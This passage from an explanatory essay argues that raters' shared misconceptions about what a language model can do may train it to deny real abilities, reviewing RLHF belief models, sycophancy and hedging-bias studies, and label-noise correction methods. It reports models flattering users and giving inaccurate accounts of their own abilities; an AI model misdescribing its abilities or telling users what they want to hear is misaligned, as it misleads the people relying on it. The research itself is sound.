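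Raters may also differ from the public. Like raters, the participants in Vafa and colleagues' study were paid to judge language models online, but they predicted answers rather than grading self-descriptions. Raters see far more answers than most people do, so they may notice improvements that others miss. They also see many more mistakes, and in that study mistakes changed people's minds more often than successes did.

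## How a rater's beliefs change the grades

A rater's false belief about a model does damage only if it changes the grade. The second premise is that such beliefs do change grades, so that accurate self-descriptions get lower grades than denials of ability.

The most direct evidence comes from *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method of training on human grades. The paper proposes a formula for how beliefs about an agent's skill affect a rater's choices, analyzes the harm a wrong belief can do, and reports an experiment in which people graded clips of a self-driving car.

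### Choosing by what happens next

Suppose a car can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland, and a rater watches a clip of each. The car stays on the road in both. If the car will drive perfectly after training, the cliff road is better because it saves time. If it will still make mistakes, it will eventually go over the edge, so the rater should prefer the inland road. The right grade depends on how well the car will drive after training, which neither clip shows.

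Earlier formulas for raters' choices leave this out. Some assume that the rater adds up the rewards visible in the clip, and others that the rater judges each action by how well a perfect agent could do after it. Dandekar and colleagues replace the perfect agent with the one the rater expects. For each action in a clip, their formula uses the advantage, A, which is how much better or worse the agent would do by taking that action than by behaving as usual, if it then goes on to act as the rater expects. The score of a clip is

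S = A₀ + γA₁ + γ²A₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The probability that the rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^−α(S₁ − S₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with S in place of the reward. A larger α means the rater picks the higher-scoring clip more consistently. Two raters who want the same thing and watch the same clips can still disagree, because they have different drivers in mind.

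The formula also applies to a model's statement about its ability if the rater considers what the user will do after reading it. Suppose a user who reads "I usually get these right" gives the multiplication problem to the model, while a user who reads "I can't do these" uses a calculator. Let a correct product be worth 1 to the user for the time it saves, and a wrong one −4. If the rater believes the model's success rate is b, they value the claim at b − 4(1 − b), which is above zero only if b is above 80 percent. At the model's true rate of 90 percent, the claim is worth 0.5. A rater who believes the rate is 60 percent values it at −1 and prefers the denial. This rater may be trying only to spare the user a wrong answer, without considering honesty.

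### What a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues define a rater's ideal belief about an agent as the one that leads the rater to give the grades that train the best possible agent. Expecting perfection is ideal if the agent can behave perfectly and raters supply an unlimited number of grades without mistakes. Otherwise, a lower expectation may be better.

Let δ be the difference between the rater's estimate of an action's value and the ideal estimate, and let J be the total discounted reward the trained agent can expect, or its return. They prove that

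J(rater's belief) ≥ J(ideal belief) − δ / (1 − γ)

A wrong estimate matters only if it makes a worse action look like the best one. Each time the agent takes that worse action, it loses at most δ. If it did so at every step, the losses would add up to at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which equals δ / (1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.9, that is ten times δ. An agent that rarely reaches a situation where this happens loses much less.

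A single graded answer has no later steps, so γ is 0 and the loss is at most δ. In the multiplication example, the rater values the claim at −1 when its true value is 0.5, so δ is 1.5. The actual loss is 0.5, the value the user misses by using the calculator.

The proof assumes that raters compare single actions and never contradict their own estimates, and that the agent learns about each situation separately. Training a language model on one answer also changes its answers to other questions, so the bound does not measure how far a mistaken grade for multiplication would spread. The bound is also only an upper limit on the damage and does not show that any occurs.

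Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent on a seven-by-seven grid to see what happens when raters misjudge an agent's limits. Reaching the goal earned the agent 200 points, and falling off either of two cliffs lost it 200. The agent moved at random a fixed share of the time, and a simulated rater graded 100 random journeys based on its belief about that share. The table gives the agent's average return after training.

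| Rater's belief about random moves | No random moves | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Raters who thought that a faultless agent moved at random half the time cut its return from 7.92 to 3.47. Those who thought it did so 30 percent of the time were closer to the truth but did more damage, so a bigger mistake does not always do more damage. The agent that moved at random 10 percent of the time even did better with raters who thought it faultless than with raters whose beliefs were accurate.

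On this grid, underestimating the agent did more harm than overestimating it. Treating a faultless agent as one that moved at random half the time lost 4.45 points, while the opposite mistake lost 1.09. The reverse could be true on a grid with cliffs in different places. The researchers programmed the simulated raters to follow the belief formula, so the results show only what would happen if people graded this way.

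### The driving experiment

Dandekar and colleagues randomly assigned 259 participants to three groups. One group first watched a simulated self-driving car obey traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower car. A second group watched the car drift across lanes and crash. The control group saw neither video.

Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in every clip, but in each pair it drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other. In one pair, the car overtook a slow driver in one clip and stayed behind in the other. Overtaking saves time, but rewarding it is a bad idea if the car might swerve while returning to its lane.

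Checks for attention and data quality left 146 people. The researchers dropped four at random from each of the two larger groups to leave 46 in each group. They averaged each person's answers and compared the groups. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen good driving did, with a p-value of 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons. If the videos made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 1.5 percent of the time.

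The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If every person from the crash group were paired with every person from the good-driving group, the person from the crash group would be more cautious in about 65 percent of pairs, ignoring ties. The control group did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. The experiment therefore shows a difference between two opposite beliefs, but not that either video changed people's initial views.

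The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The researchers reasoned that online participants who report low confidence are often rushing. But a crash video might change how sure people feel as well as what they prefer, so the remaining answers might come from different kinds of people in each group. The filter also removes anyone who is genuinely unsure, and many raters are probably unsure whether a model can multiply.

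Another possibility is that the crash reminded people of the dangers of driving in general. To check this, the researchers asked the two groups that had seen a video which skills the car still needed to learn, and had GPT-4 rate the safety concerns in their replies. The ratings were lower after the crash video, which suggests that people thought worse of this car in particular, although someone newly nervous about traffic might have written similar comments.

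This is good evidence that expectations about skill can change grades. It is weaker evidence about how raters grade self-descriptions, because participants judged driving they could see rather than statements that could be true or false. A misconception might affect the grade of a self-description more, since the rater has little else to judge it by.

### Agreement with the user

Large collections of preference pairs record what raters chose in ordinary work, but seldom what the raters believed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset published by Anthropic, to study sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs.

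Each feature had a value of +1 or −1, depending on which answer had more of it, or 0 if the two were equal. A logistic regression predicted the rater's choice from a weighted sum of these values, with a prior that pulled the weights towards zero. It correctly predicted 71.3 percent of choices in pairs that were not used to fit it. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72 percent, so the features captured most of what the larger model had learned.

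No single feature of an answer changed its probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50 to 56 percent. Agreement with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the strongest effects, though an authoritative tone had a stronger effect in some of the checks. More truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, but raters can reward only what they believe is true.

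The regression measured agreement with beliefs that the user had stated or implied in the conversation. HH-RLHF's raters had to choose as if they had written the requests themselves, so their beliefs and the user's were probably often the same. But if a user only asks whether the model can multiply, and the rater thinks it can't, the text doesn't reveal the rater's belief, so GPT-4 couldn't have labeled either answer as agreeing with it.

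Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and asked crowdworkers to choose between a persuasive answer that endorsed a user's misconception and a truthful one that explained the mistake. The crowdworkers usually chose the truthful answer, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. In a similar comparison, the preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the false answer higher 45 percent of the time for the hardest misconceptions. When the truthful answer corrected the user without an explanation, the preference model scored the false answer higher for 95 percent of all the misconceptions. If a rater believes an AI model can't multiply four-digit numbers, the model's accurate "I can multiply four-digit numbers" is also a correction without an explanation. The claim might get a better grade if it mentioned a test result.

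Later work found a weaker preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (in which users vote on answers to their own questions) and Community Alignment (which has raters from five countries). A language model scored how far each answer agreed with the user. It also judged whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy.

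Raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of HH-RLHF comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Cases where only the preferred answer agreed when it should not have were at most 2.3 points more common than cases where only the rejected answer did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple story that people teach models to flatter them.

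One of the categories, contested claims about the nature of AI, is close to self-descriptions. For these claims, raters favoured agreement by 11.1 points in HH-RLHF and 12.1 in Chatbot Arena, but leaned slightly against it, by 3.2 points, in Community Alignment. Fewer than one in ten conversations in each dataset included claims about AI. The results also do not separate users who underestimate AI from those who overestimate it. Agreeing with the first group would produce false modesty, and agreeing with the second would produce overclaiming.

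### Attitudes, instructions and missing opinions

Studies of other labelling tasks have measured raters' beliefs directly. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were, and then to fill in questionnaires about their attitudes. One questionnaire measured denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities. People who scored higher on it rated anti-Black posts as less racist (correlation −0.57) and less offensive (correlation −0.51). Their scores account for about a third of the variation between people in how racist they rated those posts.

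The link also appeared in a second study, closer to ordinary labelling work, in which 173 people rated 571 posts. People who held the same attitudes were more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic, so the attitudes did not make them more lenient overall. Raters who underestimate language models may similarly be strict about some claims and lenient about others.

These are correlations, and people who differ in one attitude usually differ in others, such as their politics. Raters might also be easier to correct about a model's success rate at multiplication than about whether a post is offensive, which is partly a question of values. But that does not make an uncorrected belief about multiplication any less likely to affect their grades.

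Instructions can have a similar effect on people who hold no particular belief. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked at 14 collections of test questions that crowdworkers had written after reading a few examples. On average, 73 percent of the examples shared one pattern of wording, and the same pattern appeared in about 60 percent of the workers' questions. In a small experiment, ten participants wrote questions about how long events last. The pattern "how long" appeared in 68 percent of the questions written with examples to read and 38 percent of those written without. For questions about who or what a text refers to, the figures for "what is the name" were 32 and 8 percent.

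There were only ten participants, and they wrote questions rather than grading answers. Still, if a guideline illustrates honesty with several examples of a model admitting that it can't do something, raters might learn to look for admissions, and would then favour denials of skills that the guideline never mentions.

Some raters may have no opinion about what AI can do. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research to argue that people often answer questions they have no view on, or form a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that raters' inconsistencies were skewed in particular directions, so they didn't cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. A rater who has never wondered whether chatbots can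 multiply has no mistaken belief to act on, and may choose the answer that sounds better.

### The advantage of confident wording

Raters tend to mark down answers that sound unsure, which could protect a model from false modesty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted hedges such as "I'm not sure" in four datasets used to train a public reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02 percent of rejected texts and 4.47 percent of preferred ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9 percent less often than plain ones. They also chose plain texts 9 percent more often than texts with phrases such as "I'm certain".

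*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports a slightly different result. In its experiment, which varied how assertive the answers were, people preferred the more assertive ones, and assertiveness also distorted their marking of errors. The two results are compatible, because a text can sound assertive without stating how certain it is.

Reward models seem to penalize hedging more than people do. Zhou and colleagues had the public reward model score the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the model would choose the plain version more than 99 percent of the time with a difference that large. The openings contained no answer, so the test may exaggerate the difference. But *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also concludes that standard training can turn slight imbalances in human choices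 into larger biases in the models that learn from them.

The bias persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including one at the top of a public ranking, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. All five preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged one, though a good reward model should do the reverse. Adding the hedge to the correct answer also reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6 percent on average.

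### When dislike of hedging outweighs disbelief

A dislike of hedging doesn't give raters a reason to reject every modest claim, because some modest claims are stated confidently. For example, "I can't multiply four-digit numbers" denies an ability without hedging.

The Bradley–Terry formula lets us compare the two influences. Suppose a rater doubts that the model can multiply, and takes D points off any claim that it can and H points off any answer that hedges. The rater is more likely to choose the claim than the denial if the claim has the higher score.

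| Claim | Denial | Claim's score minus denial's | More likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I usually get these right" | "I'm not sure I can do these" | H − D | the claim, if H is larger than D |
| "I usually get these right" | "I can't do these" | −D | the denial |
| "I think I can do these, but I'm not sure" | "I'm not sure I can do these" | −D | the denial |
| "I think I can do these, but I'm not sure" | "I can't do these" | −D − H | the denial, by a wider margin |

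Raters' dislike of hedging can help the accurate claim only when the claim is plain and the denial is hedged. It helps the denial when only the claim is hedged, and makes no difference when both are plain or both are hedged. An honest description of the model that gets 90 percent of its products right has to mention the other 10 percent. A rater might read "I make a mistake about one time in ten" as precise or as unsure, and none of these studies tested stated error rates.

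Zhou and colleagues' data give a rough estimate of H. If "9 percent less often" means that raters chose hedged texts 45.5 percent of the time and plain ones 54.5 percent, H is about 0.18. A rater who chooses the denial 70 percent of the time when both answers are equally plain has a D of about 0.85. Hedging only the denial lowers that 70 percent to 66, while hedging only the claim raises it to 74. An average dislike of hedging would outweigh disbelief only if the rater chose the denial less than 54.5 percent of the time when both answers were plain.

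No known study has measured D. It is probably small for raters with no settled view of what models can do, whose choices would depend mostly on wording. It should be larger when guidelines tell raters to penalise overclaiming. D may also be smaller for hedged claims, because a doubtful rater might find "I think I can" less objectionable than "I can". H may be larger than 0.18, because that figure comes from many kinds of text, and a hedge stands out more in a one-sentence answer about an ability than in a long summary.

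A rater who dislikes hedging can favour a false denial even without a misconception about the model. Someone who knows that the model multiplies well might still prefer a crisp "I can't do these" to a rambling, uncertain claim that it can, if the wording bothers them more than the mistake. This should be uncommon among people if H is as small as Zhou and colleagues' data suggest. The risk is greater with reward models, because Fein and colleagues found that hedging the right answer made all five they tested more likely to choose a plainly stated wrong one.

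## Why mistakes that raters share do not average out

Developers collect thousands of labels, often several for the same preference pair, and expect the mistakes to cancel. Random errors do cancel, because they are independent across raters and unrelated to an answer's content. According to the third premise, misconceptions about a model produce errors that many raters share, and these do not cancel.

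### Seven raters in ten

Take again the model that gets 90 percent of its four-digit products right, and raters who must choose between its accurate claim and a flat denial. Suppose seven raters in ten believe that it can't multiply and choose the denial 90 percent of the time. The other three choose it 10 percent of the time. The denial's share of all comparisons is then

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

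The Bradley–Terry formula, which links choices to rewards, converts a 66 percent win rate into a reward advantage of ln(0.66 / 0.34), which also happens to be about 0.66.

More labels do not change this. With 100 labels from different raters, the margin of error around 66 percent is about nine points, and with 10,000 it is about one. The developer measures raters' choices more precisely, but raters still choose the false answer more often. Majority voting increases the false answer's lead. If three raters judge each pair and the developer keeps the majority's choice, the denial wins 73 percent of the time. With five raters it wins 78 percent of the time, and with 101 it almost always wins.

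Random errors behave differently from shared ones. Suppose every rater knows that the model can multiply and would choose the accurate claim over a denial 90 percent of the time, but careless clicking reverses one label in five. The accurate claim still wins 74 percent of comparisons. The denial would win a majority only if careless clicking reversed more than half the labels.

The reward gap then affects the policy. How much depends on the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy drifts from the starting model. If the policy chooses between only these two answers, training changes the odds of a denial as follows:

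odds after training = odds before training × e^(gap / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. From an even start, a penalty of 1 leaves the denial at 66 percent, the same as its share of the raters' choices. A penalty of 0.1 takes it above 99 percent. Even a policy that began by giving the denial 1 percent of the time would end up giving it 88 percent of the time. A modest majority among raters can therefore become a nearly fixed habit in the model.

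The figure of seven in ten is only an illustration, and no known study has measured how many raters hold such a misconception. In this example the denial wins only if more than half of them do. If three in ten did, the claim would win 66 percent of comparisons. The threshold also depends on how strongly the better-informed raters favour the claim, since some might dislike its admission that the model makes mistakes. If the better-informed raters chose the denial 40 percent of the time, the two answers would tie when only one rater in five held the misconception.

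A single AI rater can replace the whole group. If it has the misconception, it will pick the denial in 90 percent of comparisons. Asking it about each pair ten times does not fix this, because its answers are not independent.

### Three models of label noise

Statisticians call mistakes in labels noise, and describe it by the chance that an item with one true label receives another. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) writes this as

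T_ij(x) = P(recorded label is j, given that the true label is i and the item is x)

These probabilities form a table called the transition matrix. The three standard noise models differ in what the probabilities may depend on.

| Noise model | The chance of an error depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | nothing | Raters click the wrong button for 10 percent of all pairs |
| Class-dependent | the true label | Raters reject 20 percent of good answers and accept 5 percent of bad ones, whatever the subject |
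| Instance-dependent | the item itself | Raters get 66 percent of pairs about multiplication wrong, and 10 percent of other pairs |

A misconception about one ability produces instance-dependent noise, which is by far the hardest of the three to handle. According to *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020), class-dependent noise with K possible labels is described by K² fixed numbers, while instance-dependent noise requires K² functions whose values can differ from item to item. If the items are photographs, the input to each function may be between ten thousand and a million numbers.

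When the items are preference pairs, whether the noise is class-dependent depends on how the pairs are sorted into classes. The true label for a pair is "the first answer is better" or "the second answer is better". If raters see the answers in random order, they should make mistakes equally often in both cases, so the noise is uniform. But a developer could instead sort pairs of self-descriptions by whether the claim or the denial of an ability is true, and the error rates for these two classes might be very different.

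### Correcting errors at known rates

Mistaken labels do not always ruin what a model learns from them. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that a program can learn from labels with class-dependent noise almost as well as from correct ones, given enough of them. Let the two labels be +1 and −1, and let ρ₊ and ρ₋ be the chances that an item with each true label receives the wrong one. Training normally minimises a loss, ℓ(t, y), which measures how badly a prediction t fits a label y. Natarajan and colleagues replace it with

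corrected loss = [(1 − ρ₋ᵧ) ℓ(t, y) − ρᵧ ℓ(t, −y)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

where y is now the recorded label. The second term subtracts some of the loss for the opposite label, to allow for the chance that the recorded one is wrong. Averaged over the random errors, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the true labels.

For example, if both error rates are 20 percent, a true label of +1 stays +1 with probability 0.8, and the corrected loss is then (0.8ℓ₊ − 0.2ℓ₋) / 0.6, where ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the ordinary losses for the two labels. The label flips to −1 with probability 0.2, and the corrected loss is then (0.8ℓ₋ − 0.2ℓ₊) / 0.6. Averaging the two corrected losses, weighted by their probabilities, cancels the ℓ₋ terms and leaves ℓ₊.

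The proof requires each error to occur independently, at a rate that depends only on the true label. The developer must also know the rate for each of the two labels, though Natarajan and colleagues tuned the rates by trial in their experiments. The two rates must add up to less than 1, and as their sum approaches 1, the guarantee weakens and training needs more data. In one test on artificial data, the methods still classified over 88 percent of items correctly after the researchers corrupted 40 percent of the labels.

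The last condition is looser than it may look, because one of the rates can exceed 50 percent. In the multiplication example, raters wrongly choose the denial 66 percent of the time when the claim is true. Suppose that when the denial is true, both groups of raters choose it 90 percent of the time, so that 10 percent of those labels are wrong. The two rates add up to 0.76. A second method from the same paper corrects for them by moving the cut-off between the labels from one half to

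(1 − 0.66 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.22

The developer would then accept a claim whenever more than 22 percent of raters chose it. This works even though most raters are wrong about the true claims, because true claims get 34 percent of the choices and false ones get 10 percent.

Only the three raters in ten without the misconception provide information about whether the model's denial of an ability is true. The other seven choose the denial 90 percent of the time whether it is true or false. If every rater did this, the error rate would be 0.9 when the denial is false and 0.1 when it is true. These rates add up to 1, so no correction based on error rates could recover the truth.

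### One error rate for all the data

A developer who does not suspect a problem with self-descriptions is likely to assume one error rate for the entire dataset. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted the corrected loss to direct preference optimization in this way. Write L(A, B) for the ordinary DPO loss when the label says that answer A beat answer B, and ε for the chance that a label is reversed. The robust loss is

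L_robust(A, B) = [(1 − ε) L(A, B) − ε L(B, A)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, the robust DPO loss equals the DPO loss on the true preferences, provided that the probability ε of a reversed label is below one half and is the same for every pair. Chowdhury and colleagues also bound the error in the trained policy. The bound is proportional to 1 / (1 − 2ε) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. When they reversed labels at random in experiments on film reviews and on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, robust DPO performed better than ordinary DPO.

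Now suppose that false denials of the model's abilities appear in 1 percent of the pairs, where 66 percent of labels are wrong, and that 10 percent of all other labels are wrong. The overall error rate is

0.01 × 0.66 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.1056

or about 10.6 percent. If a share p of the labels favours an answer, the robust loss leads the model to estimate its true support as (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε). The accurate claim has 34 percent of the labels, so its estimated support becomes

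(0.34 − 0.1056) / (1 − 0.2112) ≈ 0.30

The correction has made the mistake worse. It assumes that random errors have pulled every result towards 50 percent, so it moves each one back towards the side with more votes. That helps with the other 99 percent of pairs, where most raters are right, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy would see an improvement.

Each label pulls the policy towards the answer it favours, and the robust loss adds the same constant, ε / (1 − 2ε), to the strength of every pull. Here the constant is 0.13. More labels favour the denial than the claim, so the total pull towards the denial increases more.

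Chowdhury and colleagues compare their loss with an older one, conservative DPO, which adds a little of the loss for the opposite label instead of subtracting it. They show that conservative DPO gives a biased estimate even when the errors are random, but in this example the bias helps somewhat.

| Method | Error rate assumed | Estimated support for the accurate claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | none | 34% |
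| Conservative DPO | 10.6% | 37% |
| Robust DPO | 10.6% | 30% |
| Robust DPO formula, with the true rate for these pairs | 66% | 100% |

Conservative DPO pulls every estimate towards 50 percent, so it can weaken a false majority but never overturn it. The last row uses an ε above one half, which is outside the range the proof covers, but the algebra still works and the effect is to reverse the raters' verdict. This is safe only if we know which pairs have the 66 percent error rate, because reversing the verdict on pairs where the denial is true would teach the model to overclaim.

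In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose ε by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. If the same raters labelled the held-out data, it contains the same shared error, and the comparison will not reveal it.

### Judging raters by their agreement

Another approach is to work out which raters are reliable and give their labels more weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this without knowing any of the correct answers. Their application was medical records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and write down different things. The method runs in a loop:

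1. Guess the true answer to each question, for instance by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with these guesses to estimate how often the rater gives each label for each true answer.
3. Use the estimates to recalculate the probability of each true answer, so that reliable raters count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example of the third step. A question has two possible answers, and the first is true 20 percent of the time. Two raters choose the first answer and one chooses the second. When the first answer is true, the probabilities that these raters would give the labels they gave are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1. When the second is true, they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. Multiplying each set by how common the answer is gives

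first answer: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

second answer: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The first answer therefore has a probability of only 11 percent, although two of the three raters chose it. The method can overrule a majority when the minority has a better record.

That ability seems to be what the multiplication example needs. Passonneau and Carpenter discuss a rater who, like the raters with the misconception, gives one label 90 percent of the time regardless of the truth. Such a rater's labels contain no information, and the method would give them no weight if it had the right error rates.

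But it estimates those rates by comparing raters with a consensus that they helped to form. Suppose ten raters label every pair in a large dataset. Nearly all the pairs concern subjects other than AI abilities, and on these each rater is right 90 percent of the time, so the method rates all ten as 90 percent accurate. When seven of them choose the denial and three choose the claim, each vote changes the odds by a factor of nine, so the odds favor the denial by 9⁷ / 9³, or 6,561 to one. This calculation treats the raters' mistakes as independent. If they were, seven or more of the ten would be wrong about the same pair only about nine times in a million, but a shared misconception makes this common.

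Using only pairs in which the denial is false would not help. In a simple version of the method that estimates one accuracy figure for each rater, two explanations fit the labels equally well. Either the claims are true, and seven raters are right 10 percent of the time and three are right 90 percent, or the denials are true and the accuracies are swapped. A method that starts from the majority vote will arrive at the second explanation and rate the three better-informed raters as so unreliable that their votes for a claim count as evidence against it.

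Passonneau and Carpenter describe the same problem with raters who deliberately give wrong answers. If there are too many of them, the method cannot tell which answers are correct. They found no sign of such raters in their own data, in which up to 25 people labelled the meaning of each word. Raters who answer honestly but hold a misconception can have the same effect.

Simple measures of agreement can also hide shared mistakes. Passonneau and Carpenter remark that with these measures "two wrongs make a right", since two raters who make the same mistake agree. Two independent raters who are each 80 percent accurate agree on a wrong answer 4 percent of the time, while two raters with the multiplication misconception do so 81 percent of the time. In a project to mark names in text, annotators likewise tended to miss the same difficult names. Asking raters to predict one another's answers can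 sometimes reveal a well-informed minority, but ordinary labels do not include those predictions.

### How much noise is in real preference data?

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that 39 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, are noisy. They used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that compares labels with a model's predictions and flags those that look wrong, which flagged 125,334 of 321,600 examples. Their estimates for four other datasets ranged from 1.4 percent for PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety, to 48 percent for SHP.

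These figures do not show that raters were wrong 39 percent of the time, because many of the flagged labels may be close calls. Even the large preference model in Sharma and colleagues' study mispredicted more than a quarter of the choices in HH-RLHF. The form of the labels may also matter, since HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers people preferred, whereas the three datasets with low estimates contain scores for single answers. Pan and colleagues' method evaluates each answer separately, so an answer that won only because the other answer was worse could easily look mislabelled.

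For the third premise, the more serious limitation is that this kind of tool looks for labels that break the pattern in the rest of the data. When most raters share a mistake, their wrong labels set that pattern. In the multiplication example, the labels most likely to look suspicious are the 34 percent that favour the accurate claim. If all raters held the misconception, instead of seven in ten, those labels would fall to 10 percent of the total and the wrong ones would rise from 66 to 90 percent, so the data would look cleaner even though more of it was wrong. A low error estimate is therefore weak evidence that the labels are accurate, particularly with AI raters, which can be very consistent. The estimate for UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, was 6 percent.

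Pan and colleagues' method has the same weakness. It discards examples whose labels conflict with those of similar answers, on the assumption that correct labels are more consistent. When the researchers reversed 20 percent of the labels, the method reduced the reward model's average squared error on HelpSteer from 0.083 to 0.063. But the chance that a label was reversed depended on whether it was positive or negative, so the test did not include a false belief about one subject. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption may fail when the noise resembles the systematic patterns in correct data.

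### A shift in all ratings or in some

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result. Their reward model learns from ratings of how much better one answer is than the other, on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. It also learns thresholds, the differences in reward that separate "slightly better" from "better" and so on. They tested it with "systematic shift noise", which is meant to represent raters who misjudge the strength of a preference. Even when they shifted every training label, the model averaged 0.846 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models rank answers correctly, compared with 0.843 for clean labels. Replacing every label with a random one lowered the score to 0.532, close to guessing.

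The "systematic" shift moved each label one level up or down with equal probability, so it had no consistent direction. A shift of one level can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it cannot reverse a preference. The result is good evidence that reward models tolerate errors about how strong a preference is, but it provides little evidence about the effect of raters who consistently prefer the wrong answer.

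A shift in one direction can also be harmless if it applies to every answer. Suppose a rater would give the accurate claim 5 points and the denial 4. A stricter rater who takes 2 points off everything gives the claim 3 and the denial 2, so the claim still scores one point higher. But a rater who takes 2 points off only claims of ability gives the claim 3 and the denial 4, so the denial scores higher. Learned thresholds cannot correct this, because the same thresholds apply to every comparison in the dataset. Moving them to favour claims about multiplication would distort the results for recipes and summaries.

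Reward models do learn shared preferences of this narrower kind. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) name answer length and style as systematic biases that reward models pick up from their training data. They add that methods designed to correct one bias usually generalise poorly to others. Length is easy to measure because a program can count the words in an answer, but the text of a claim such as "I can multiply four-digit numbers" doesn't show whether it is true.

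### When labels cannot show who is right

*InstanT* (2023), a paper on learning from partly labelled data, defines a quantity as identifiable if different values of it would always produce different patterns in the data. If two values produce the same pattern, no amount of data can show which is correct.

In the multiplication example, suppose a developer knows only that raters choose the denial 66 percent of the time. Either the model can multiply and 66 percent of the labels are wrong, or it can't and 34 percent are wrong because some raters expect too much of it. The labels would be identical in both cases, so the developer can't tell which is true. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) state in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* that, in general, the transition matrix is unidentifiable when the noise depends on the item. Researchers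 get around this by adding an assumption or more information.

Some of the assumptions rule out a shared misconception in advance. According to *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, the most widely used assumption is that errors depend only on the true label. Another caps the error rate. If the cap is 50 percent, a method that relies on it will produce the result that the model in the example cannot multiply, because the cap excludes the possibility that most raters are wrong.

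Cheng and colleagues make the more suitable assumption that similar items have similar transition matrices. They argue that people tend to give similar-looking things the same label, and so make the same mistakes about them. This fits misconceptions rather well, since someone who doubts that a model can multiply probably doubts that it can divide. Under this assumption, a developer who knows the error rates for multiplication can estimate those for division, but still needs another way to find the rates for multiplication.

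Collecting several labels for each item can also help. *InstanT* proves that three independent labels are necessary and sufficient to identify the transition matrix for an item, provided they are informative. For a question with two possible answers, a label is informative only if its probabilities change with the true answer. Labels from raters with the misconception don't meet this condition, so no number of them would be enough. A mixed group like the one in the example can meet it, but even then, a calculation of this kind can separate the items into two classes without establishing which is which. Researchers usually settle that by assuming that raters are right more often than wrong, but that assumption is false here.

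*Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* adds a score to each item for how likely its label is to be correct. If the raters supply these scores, those who are sure that language models cannot multiply would report high confidence in their wrong labels, and a model trained on those labels would probably give the same wrong answers with high confidence.

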